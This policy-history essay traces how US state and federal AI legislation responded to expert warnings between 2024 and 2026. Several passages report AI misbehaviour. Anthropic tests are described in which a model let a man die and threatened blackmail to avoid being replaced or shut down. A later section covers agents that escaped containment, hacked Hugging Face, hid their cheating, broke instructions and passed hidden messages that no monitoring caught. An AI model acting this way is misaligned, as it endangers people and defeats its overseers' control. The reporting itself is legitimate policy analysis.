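Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, days after President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. She signed only after the sponsors agreed to amendments based largely on SB 53. The amended law drops the ban on releasing dangerous models but requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law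 takes effect in January 2027.

Legislatures in two states had now passed a ban of this kind with Hinton and Bengio's support, but neither governor would accept it. New York's final law resembles California's because Hochul wanted it to, not because of the endorsements.

### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a law on algorithmic discrimination on 17 May 2024, four months before Newsom's veto. It covered "high-risk" AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, or legal or government services. Developers had to document their systems' limitations. Companies using the systems had to assess their effects every year, tell people when AI was helping to make decisions about them, and let them appeal against unfavourable decisions.

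The Colorado law's main sponsor was Robert Rodriguez, the state Senate's majority leader. He had taken part in a multistate group of legislators, led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney, that met to learn about AI and compare draft bills. Consumer groups and unions supported the law, while technology and business associations opposed it. No technologist as prominent as Hinton or Musk campaigned for it. Technologists may have contributed indirectly, since researchers such as Buolamwini had helped make biased software a familiar problem, but legislators and advocacy groups did the immediate work on the law.

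Maroney's own bill was similar to Colorado's and also had no famous champion. The governors' decisions explain the bills' different outcomes better than anyone's fame does. Maroney's bill died in Connecticut that May after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. Polis also had doubts, but he signed Colorado's bill and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

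Rodriguez abandoned an attempt to revise the Colorado law in May 2025. In a special session that August, legislators could not agree on changes and postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Musk's xAI sued to block it. The following month, legislators replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer a human review, but they will no longer have a general duty to prevent discrimination.

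In both states, legislators first voted for a duty to prevent harm, but mostly a duty to disclose survived. Famous researchers were prominent in one state and nearly absent in the other, so their involvement probably did not decide that outcome.

### What sways state legislators

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied why early state laws on AI attracted support from both parties. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, following an earlier email experiment, and received 129 responses from 44 states, about 2% of the legislators they contacted. None of the responses came from California. They also conducted four case studies of laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

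Legislators in both parties worried about AI's social risks, and 65% preferred to start regulating immediately. But 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On ethical questions, both parties ranked academics second among seven groups worth listening to, but Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

Two Colorado cases suggest that academics can help a bill win votes from both parties. In 2021 a bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it and ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, but no academics appeared. A year later, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it.

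The academics may have helped, but the opposition was also much weaker in 2022. Only two witnesses testified against the restrictions, and a representative of the state's police chiefs supported a pause on buying the technology. The second law also differed in restricting government agencies rather than private companies.

Bias was the more divisive way to describe the problem. In Idaho, a Republican sponsored a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. The bill won unanimous support after the sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept only the requirement that the public could see how it worked. The bail industry, which such software threatened, helped to draft the bill. In Illinois, both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, but some Republicans objected two years later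 when Democrats wanted employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and her colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they can't tell how often the same disagreements stopped a bill from passing.

In an earlier study, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues found that states enacted only 27 of 181 AI bills introduced between 2018 and 2022. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, and somewhat more likely when Democrats controlled the government. The inflation result is shaky because the researchers used one national figure per year, so they had only a few values to compare.

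They also estimated that when a consumer protection bill on AI reached a final vote, a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting for it and a Republican 84%. Most bills fail long before that stage. A lopsided vote such as SB 1047's 32 to 1 is therefore normal for a bill that gets so far, and is little evidence of a famous supporter's influence.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim examined more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills did better when they had more co-sponsors and when the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Wiener had that alignment when he sponsored SB 1047 and still lost, because the dispute was largely among Democrats.

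Neither statistical study measured expert endorsements, so their effect has to be judged from individual cases. In California, endorsements mainly helped politicians defend their positions. Hinton and Bengio helped Wiener answer the charge that he was legislating against science fiction, and Li's criticism let opponents say that they cared about AI safety but disliked this bill. There is no clear case of a legislator switching sides because of any of them. Li proved more useful in the end, because the governor needed such a defence. When Newsom signed SB 53, he could say that he was following the advice of a panel led by Li, a critic of the bill he had vetoed.

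## 2025 to mid-2026: competition with China, job losses and a revived safety debate

### Altman's second Senate appearance

Sam Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked for an agency to license powerful AI models. He testified to the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, who had also chaired Congress's first AI hearing in 2016. Cruz opened by saying America had to beat China. He compared AI to the early internet, which he thought had flourished because Washington regulated it lightly.

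Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful it would be to create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, official transcript, 2025). The table compares Altman's positions at the two hearings.

| | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A new agency would license the most powerful models | "Disastrous" |
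| Safety standards | The agency would enforce them, with tests for dangers such as self-copying | Companies should work them out first, and government could adopt them later |
| Outside checks | Independent audits | Voluntary work with the US AI Safety Institute |

Cruz's wording may have made Altman's answer harsher. Cruz had just described SB 1047, the safety bill that California's governor vetoed, as a "California DMV for AI model registration", after the state office that registers cars. But the agency Altman wanted in 2023 would also have approved models in advance, so he was rejecting his own proposal regardless of the wording.

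Altman still wanted some rules, and said no when Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough. But he said he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He preferred a single, light federal framework, because he thought companies would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of state rules.

Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, did not believe that Altman had simply learned more. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called him "phenomenal at reading the room" and pointed out that OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was asking the Senate for regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, also guessed that Altman was representing his business and going along with the mood. OpenAI had also changed. According to Goldman (2025),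 in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, half of the staff working on long-term risks had left by the summer of 2024, and nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales.

Other executives changed their positions too, so Altman's character can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft had also supported licensing in 2023, but its president, Brad Smith, now told Cruz that approval requirements would slow innovation. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a notable shift among several industry leaders. They all faced a new political situation, as President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January and Cruz now controlled the committee.

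The senators seem to have changed their minds before Altman did. In 2023 Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch both wanted a new agency. Now Schatz, speaking for the Democrats, said he didn't think anybody "even on this side of the dais" was proposing European-style approval. Altman was agreeing with a view that most of the committee already held, so his testimony is poor evidence that he persuaded anyone.

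Senators asked mostly about electricity, chips and China, though Edward Markey of Massachusetts pressed Altman and Smith on discrimination, and both agreed that algorithms could be biased. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better about "Terminator and Skynet" knowing that the witnesses were in charge.

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, recalled that Altman had said in his office the year before that AI could eliminate upwards of 70% of jobs. The public learned of this private remark only because Peters repeated it. Altman did not dispute it, but his public answer was much milder. He said nobody knew how fast jobs would change, that it "could be pretty fast", and that the best preparation was to give people AI tools early.

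### The Senate rejects a ban on state laws

Three days after the hearing, House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. They put the ban in Trump's tax and spending bill, but without the federal framework Altman wanted in place of the state laws. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban.

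Senate rules keep most provisions that don't affect the budget out of such bills, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and 40 state attorneys general of both parties opposed the ban. Child-safety groups and musicians also objected.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, decided the outcome. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to stop people from using AI to copy musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and artists' likenesses. Critics warned that the exemptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

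Fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it. Cruz himself voted for removal once he saw that he had lost, as did other senators who had been willing to accept the ban.

Prominent technologists had argued about the ban, but there is little sign that they determined the result. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in the *New York Times* on 5 June that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt, and that Congress should make AI companies publish how they test for dangers. This gave opponents of the ban an ally in the industry. But Blackburn's stated concerns were children and artists, and she had been asking about musicians' pay since Altman's first hearing. The governors wanted to keep their powers.

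The ban's supporters tried again that autumn to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, but failed. In December Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, which he could do without Congress.

### Jack Clark and the race with China

On 25 June, six days before the Senate's vote, Jack Clark of Anthropic testified to a House committee devoted to competition with China. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened the hearing by calling AI the centre of a "new Cold War". Clark appeared with Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defence think tank, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

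Clark said America could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to "get safety right". He thought companies could build "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, more government testing of AI models and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies.

Four of the 14 members who asked questions, two from each party, raised the loss of human control as a concern of their own. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), shows where some of their questions came from.

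Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip that he said came from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". He then described an experiment that Anthropic had published the week before, in which researchers told an AI model that a man wanted to replace it and gave it the chance to let him die. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to confirm that the model had let the man die to save itself. Clark confirmed this and stressed that Anthropic had set up an extreme test to study such behaviour.

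Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a related test that Clark had described in his newsletter. Researchers had given Anthropic's model Claude access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to shut Claude down and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Dunn wanted to know whether his own computer might use his banking data against him.

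Clark told Dunn not to worry, because American companies did and published this kind of research, whereas nobody would hear about the same behaviour in a Chinese model. Dunn asked whether a model could behave normally for months before changing. Clark said it could, and that an Anthropic team would need about a month to check one model for such hidden behaviour. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

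These exchanges are good evidence that Anthropic influenced what members talked about. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn asked about specific experiments the company had recently published, and Krishnamoorthi also mentioned something Clark had told him at an earlier meeting. Members could discuss these experiments in detail because the results were published, unlike those of the tests behind Amodei's 2023 forecast about biological weapons.

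But the discussion kept returning to China. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, understood that AI systems might soon do their own research and write their own rules, sometimes in ways people couldn't control. He asked how America could use this ability while keeping it from China, and what "red line" the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered that the danger would start when any system could build its own successors. Moran said he absolutely agreed and added, "We have to win this race."

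Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, was less certain that winning would help. She asked whether China, Russia or any other country, "including our own", could lose control of its systems and create an independent AI that everyone would have to deal with. She had used up her time on other subjects, so she asked for written answers.

Beall distinguished the commercial and military race with China, which he thought America should try to win, from a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he wanted narrow talks with China about how to reduce the danger. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, saw superintelligence mainly as a prize and thought the first country to build it would set the rules for everyone else.

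Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but he worried that safety would slow America down. Clark disagreed, comparing AI safety to airbags and seat belts, which had made people more willing to buy cars. Mahnken thought that too much emphasis on safety would "absolutely" slow the country down.

The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought Clark had been helpful but had held back, and should have explained to Dunn how serious the problem was instead of reassuring him. The same article quotes Peter Wildeford, a commentator on AI policy, calling the hearing Congress's most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence. That is debatable after Bengio and Russell's Senate testimony in July 2023, but this time several members raised loss of control, whereas in 2023 it was mainly Richard Blumenthal.

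Clark was also more cautious about mandatory testing than his company had been. In 2023 Amodei had supported requiring models to pass safety tests before release. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether outside verification should be compulsory for some high-risk uses, Clark said that it was too early and that experts first had to agree on the tests, which he hoped they would do within a year. But he opposed leaving states powerless before Congress had acted. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, told his colleagues that he hoped Clark's answer would inform their votes on the ban.

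### Amodei's forecast about office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He suggested a "token tax", which would give the government a small share of the money companies earn each time someone uses their models.

This was a prediction, and Anthropic's evidence at the time showed nothing so drastic. Clark told Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, that people mostly used Anthropic's models to do more work themselves, especially programming and paperwork, though he expected other effects later. Khanna suggested a government programme to give young people their first jobs. Clark advised starting by collecting more data from AI companies. Beall said he feared that people would become "not just unemployed" but "unemployable".

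Amodei's numbers spread quickly, though not always accurately. At the June hearing, Tokuda credited him with the idea of a token tax but said he had forecast the loss of 10% to 20% of office jobs. Amodei had given that range for unemployment across the whole workforce, and his figure for entry-level office jobs was much higher.

In October, Bernie Sanders of Vermont published a report by Democratic staff of the Senate committee that deals with labour. The report cites Amodei and estimates that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff produced this number by asking ChatGPT to judge how much of each occupation's work AI could do, so it is much weaker evidence than a study of what employers have done. Sanders proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and seats for workers on company boards.

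Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in November, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired or retrained, and how many posts they had left empty. The department would publish the results. The bill does not cite Amodei, but in the announcement Hawley said that "experts" expected unemployment of up to 10% to 20% within five years, the same range and period Amodei had given.

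Amodei therefore probably influenced how both senators described the problem, but there is less evidence that he influenced their solutions. Sanders had introduced a bill for a 32-hour work week in March 2024, more than a year before the forecast. Schumer's group had already backed a bill to count the jobs that automation destroyed and created. Neither senator's proposal included the token tax, Amodei's most distinctive idea.

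Amodei's warning was easy for legislators to repeat because it included a number and a date. Hawley had worried about jobs since at least 2023, when he asked Altman about them, and the forecast gave him a new reason to act.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

On 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, or S. 2938. Two years after their framework, they had written a bill on the most advanced models. Its main provisions work as follows:

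- **Coverage.** The bill applies to developers of AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order and California's law.
- **Testing.** The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme to test these systems, partly in secret. Its staff would imitate attackers and try to get round the systems' safeguards.
- **Access.** Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.
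- **Penalties.** A developer that did not comply could not release its system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.
- **Harms.** The department would estimate the chance of loss of control, use by terrorists or hostile governments, and damage to critical infrastructure. It would also look for "scheming", in which a system deceives the people overseeing it. The list includes serious harm to civil liberties, competition and the job market.
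- **Permanent rules.** Within 360 days the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for lasting federal oversight, based on the test results. The department would also help Congress consider what to do if a system approached superintelligence, and nationalisation is one of the options the bill mentions.
- **Expiry.** The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would require developers to submit their models for testing, but the models would not have to pass. It is therefore weaker than the licensing in the senators' 2023 framework. Congress would first find out how dangerous the models were and then decide whether to restrict them. The government could still block the release of a model whose developer refused to cooperate, which is close to what Schatz had said nobody was proposing.

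The testimony that most closely matches the bill came from Beall, not from a famous researcher. In June he had urged the House to establish "a classified test and evaluation program" to measure the risks of losing control and of weaponisation. The bill has secret testing and covers both risks. His group may have given senators the same advice, but Beall and the senators could also both have borrowed the idea from Biden, who in October 2024 had directed the Energy Department to test, partly through classified work, whether AI could increase nuclear dangers.

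Blumenthal had been calling for outside tests since 2023, so he did not need a new warning. Hawley's position had changed more. At Altman's first hearing he had distrusted regulators, but now he wanted a federal department to inspect the companies' most valuable secrets. Since then he had heard from Bengio, Russell and several former insiders, and he had fought the ban on state laws that summer. There is no single moment in the record when one of these witnesses changed Hawley's mind.

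### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and under control, and until the public strongly supported doing so.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Steve Wozniak signed. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden; and Prince Harry. Legislators in either party could cite these names as evidence that concern about superintelligence was not confined to their opponents or to computer scientists.

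Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 extinction statement, but none of them signed this one, which asked for a ban on what their companies were trying to build. The call for a ban gave legislators a proposal they could turn into a bill, but it lost the company leaders' support.

The statement can't have prompted S. 2938, which was introduced three weeks earlier. The statement also called for much more than Hawley and Blumenthal did. They proposed testing advanced systems and left open whether to prohibit any.

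### Spring 2026: Sanders and the White House

Congress did not move steadily towards the signatories' view. A Senate hearing on 3 March 2026 emphasised practical uses of AI, and House members held a roundtable on the technology on 16 April. Meanwhile, Sanders publicised the dangers. He discussed AI with Hinton before an audience at Georgetown University in November 2025 and held a panel with American and Chinese scientists on 29 April 2026.

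Sanders's choice of guests challenged how most of Congress discussed the subject. At Clark's hearing, Mahnken had said he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks. If both countries could lose control of AI, Chinese scientists might help to prevent it. The panel shows what Sanders wanted his colleagues to consider, but it does not show that they agreed.

In December 2025, Sanders also called for a moratorium on building new AI data centres, arguing that democracy needed time to catch up with the technology. He later turned the demand into a bill, which would go further than S. 2938 because companies need data centres to train and run their models. Even the signatories of the 2023 pause letter had not asked for a halt to construction.

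Warnings from scientists were only one reason to support the idea. Many communities already objected to data centres because of their noise and their use of water and power. At a hearing in May 2025, John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had told Smith about a report that data centres might raise household electricity bills by as much as 20%, and Markey had complained about diesel fumes and the strain on water supplies. Sanders could therefore appeal to people worried about electricity costs as well as to those worried about their jobs or survival, and no one could tell from a senator's vote for his bill which of these concerns had been persuasive.

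The executive branch changed course faster than Congress. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that officials who wanted to speed up AI had lost influence, and judged that a moratorium on state AI laws had become even less likely. David Sacks, who had favoured looser controls on chip exports, had left his post as White House AI chief for an advisory council.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order for nominally voluntary reviews of new models, Semafor reported. The administration had already blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced systems. It then asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. Thirteen months earlier, Altman had told Cruz that government approval would be disastrous. Congress had still not voted on S. 2938, so the White House made these demands without a law setting out what a company had to prove before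 releasing a model.

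## July to December 2026: escaped AI agents, warnings from the labs and Congress's response

Until July 2026, technologists who warned legislators about losing control of AI had no serious real-world case to cite. Then an agent running on some of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped from a security test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and datasets, as Cameron reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). More than a thousand agents took part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. They were looking for answers to a task OpenAI had set them. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

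The breach fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event because it was sudden, it harmed a particular company, and most legislators learned of it when the public did. But nobody died, and some of the facts came out slowly. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that the agents also took over a German wiki for two months and that no monitoring system caught it. Two outside researchers discovered the takeover by searching the internet. In September, six research groups said that the agents had used at least ten more sites to pass messages.

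Those later discoveries became public at about the same time as the warnings from AI companies' staff, so the order of events matters.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and warnings | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 July | News of the Hugging Face breach spreads | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28–30 July | Altman visits Washington | Lawmakers ask him about the breach and new models |
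| 3 September | OpenAI releases a new model | Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8–11 September | Current and former lab staff warn of extinction | Senators of both parties question OpenAI about the breach |
| 12 September | Amodei, Altman and Musk call for slower development | Two senators discuss their draft bill that night |
| 14–16 September | Sanders arranges a private briefing by Hinton and two others | Trump calls the danger a hoax; Hawley and Blumenthal ask for a vote on their bill |
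| 29–30 September | Daniel Kokotajlo testifies | Senate talks stall; companies sign a voluntary accord |
| November | | Democrats win control of Congress; House members outline the SAFE AI Act |
| 3 December | | Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act |

### Two bills that were ready before the breach

On 23 July, two bipartisan pairs of House members each introduced a bill on the most advanced AI. At least one of the bills was well under way before the Hugging Face incident, though the timing makes both look like responses to it.

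Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a forerunner of their FRONTIER Act on 4 June. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, had motivated her.

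Trahan was therefore reacting to a product rather than a warning, although Anthropic's April announcement was also a kind of warning, because it described both what Mythos could do and how hackers might misuse it. Unlike Amodei's 2023 warning to legislators about what AI might soon do, this one came with a working model.

The FRONTIER Act had six original sponsors, three from each party. They wanted large AI developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the sponsors also wanted uniform national standards, to avoid differing state rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the framework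 they had been working on since before the breach.

The other bill was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Lieu had already signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Moran had asked Jack Clark in 2025 about AI systems that people couldn't control. Stuart Russell had asked the Senate for a kill switch in July 2023, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required one.

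### Altman's July meetings

Altman's visit to Washington also had an earlier origin. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026) reported on 22 July that he planned to brief the administration and lawmakers the following week about OpenAI's next models. By the time he arrived, the White House was monitoring the breach (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

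*Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman and Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Altman's talks with lawmakers covered the new models, the breach and regulation, according to *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (The American Bazaar, 2026). The breach thus changed what lawmakers wanted to hear from him, though it didn't cause the trip.

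According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), Altman told reporters on 29 July that he supported federal AI legislation. His statement was compatible with the light federal framework he had asked for in 2025. "Federal legislation" can mean either a licensing requirement or a law that mainly stops states from regulating AI.

On 3 September, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. He cited the Hugging Face attack and argued that companies should not be allowed to continue if their leaders admitted they were losing control. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and Greg Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. In 2016, Brockman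 had told senators that such intelligence could be ten to a hundred years away.

### A week of warnings

The most alarming warnings began a few days later, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly about the threat their products posed to human survival.

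Congress was still on its summer break, but some lawmakers were "jolted awake" by Coxon's warning, according to Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published a five-step plan that included certifying new models, imposing criminal penalties on companies and creating a new federal agency.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open, for now", using Kingdon's term. He asked Congress to pass national safety rules before it adjourned, and to prefer meaningful action to perfect policy. The Next Web was sceptical, noting that OpenAI wanted rules built around requirements the company said it already met. A political fund financed by OpenAI's president was meanwhile spending to oppose state regulation.

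ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators of both parties demanded information from OpenAI about the breach that week, and Josh Hawley opened an investigation. The breach had been public for seven weeks. The staff warnings may have made it seem more urgent, but the summer break had also delayed any response, and senators had new questions after recent reports about other sites.

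On 12 September, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for greater government oversight and slower AI development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes an essay in which Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI companies, with offices, badges and laptops, so that they could watch safety practices from inside. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

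Amodei also wanted leading companies, with help from democratic governments, to agree on limits to how fast AI could advance. He ranked possible agreements with rivals such as China by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Tests before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be hardest. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

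Altman, who had criticised the pause letter in 2023, now wanted a slowdown. Some senators had thought a slowdown was unrealistic because companies would never accept one, but now companies were asking for it. The executives still had reasons not to slow down alone. Both companies were competing for customers and had been heading for very large stock market flotations, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year.

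### The Senate draft that nobody introduced

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, were already writing a safety bill that people told Gold was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz, who had asked ten years earlier when Skynet would go online, said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

On the night of the executives' statements, Thune spoke to Klobuchar about a "path forward" for the bill, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). No other warning from 2015 to 2026 is so clearly linked in time to a conversation between two senators about a specific bill, but their draft already existed and they were discussing how to advance it. Thune wanted to reduce the more advanced threats without harming America's position in the AI race.

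Disagreements over the bill most likely to pass were already public. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee that would handle the bill, raised concerns about it on 9 September. The main dispute was over how much the companies would police themselves, and it divided the companies even though their executives agreed that AI was dangerous. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the bill would leave too much to the industry, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

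On 16 September a coalition including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for, as a minimum, binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. It gave the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as its reasons.

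By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz, frustrated, said they still lacked bipartisan agreement on the text. Another obstacle was that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and neither party had that many.

John Kennedy, who had raised human extinction at Altman's first hearing, planned to seek unanimous consent for a narrower bill requiring AI companies to have a kill switch that they, rather than the government, would control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill quickly, but a single senator can block it by objecting. According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after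 them.

### Trump, Johnson and a voluntary accord

President Trump rejected the warnings, writing on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). He asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy, and claimed that China would do nothing to hold AI back. Trump treated the companies' request for regulation as a reason for suspicion, whereas Dick Durbin had taken a similar request in 2023 as a reason to listen.

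House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder but had more direct control over legislation. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the election. He could stop bills that already had support. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

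Trump did not ignore the companies, however. On 29 September he hosted their leaders at the White House, where Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord does not concern only AI that surpasses people.)

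In early December a White House task force gave the developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford in the newsletter Transformer. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the deadline and would also form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

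The accord gave the executives part of their plan, outside auditors, but left out the binding rules that the coalition wanted. It creates no legal duty that a court could enforce, though a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face embarrassment or the president's displeasure.

### Hinton's briefing and Kokotajlo's testimony

Sanders invited Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to hold a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Cotra is an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. None of the speakers came from an AI company, whereas Schumer had filled his first forum with executives. Sanders had announced his ban two weeks earlier, so the briefing was meant to persuade colleagues rather than being the source of his own view. Because the briefing was private, there is no transcript of the senators' questions to compare with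 their later bills.

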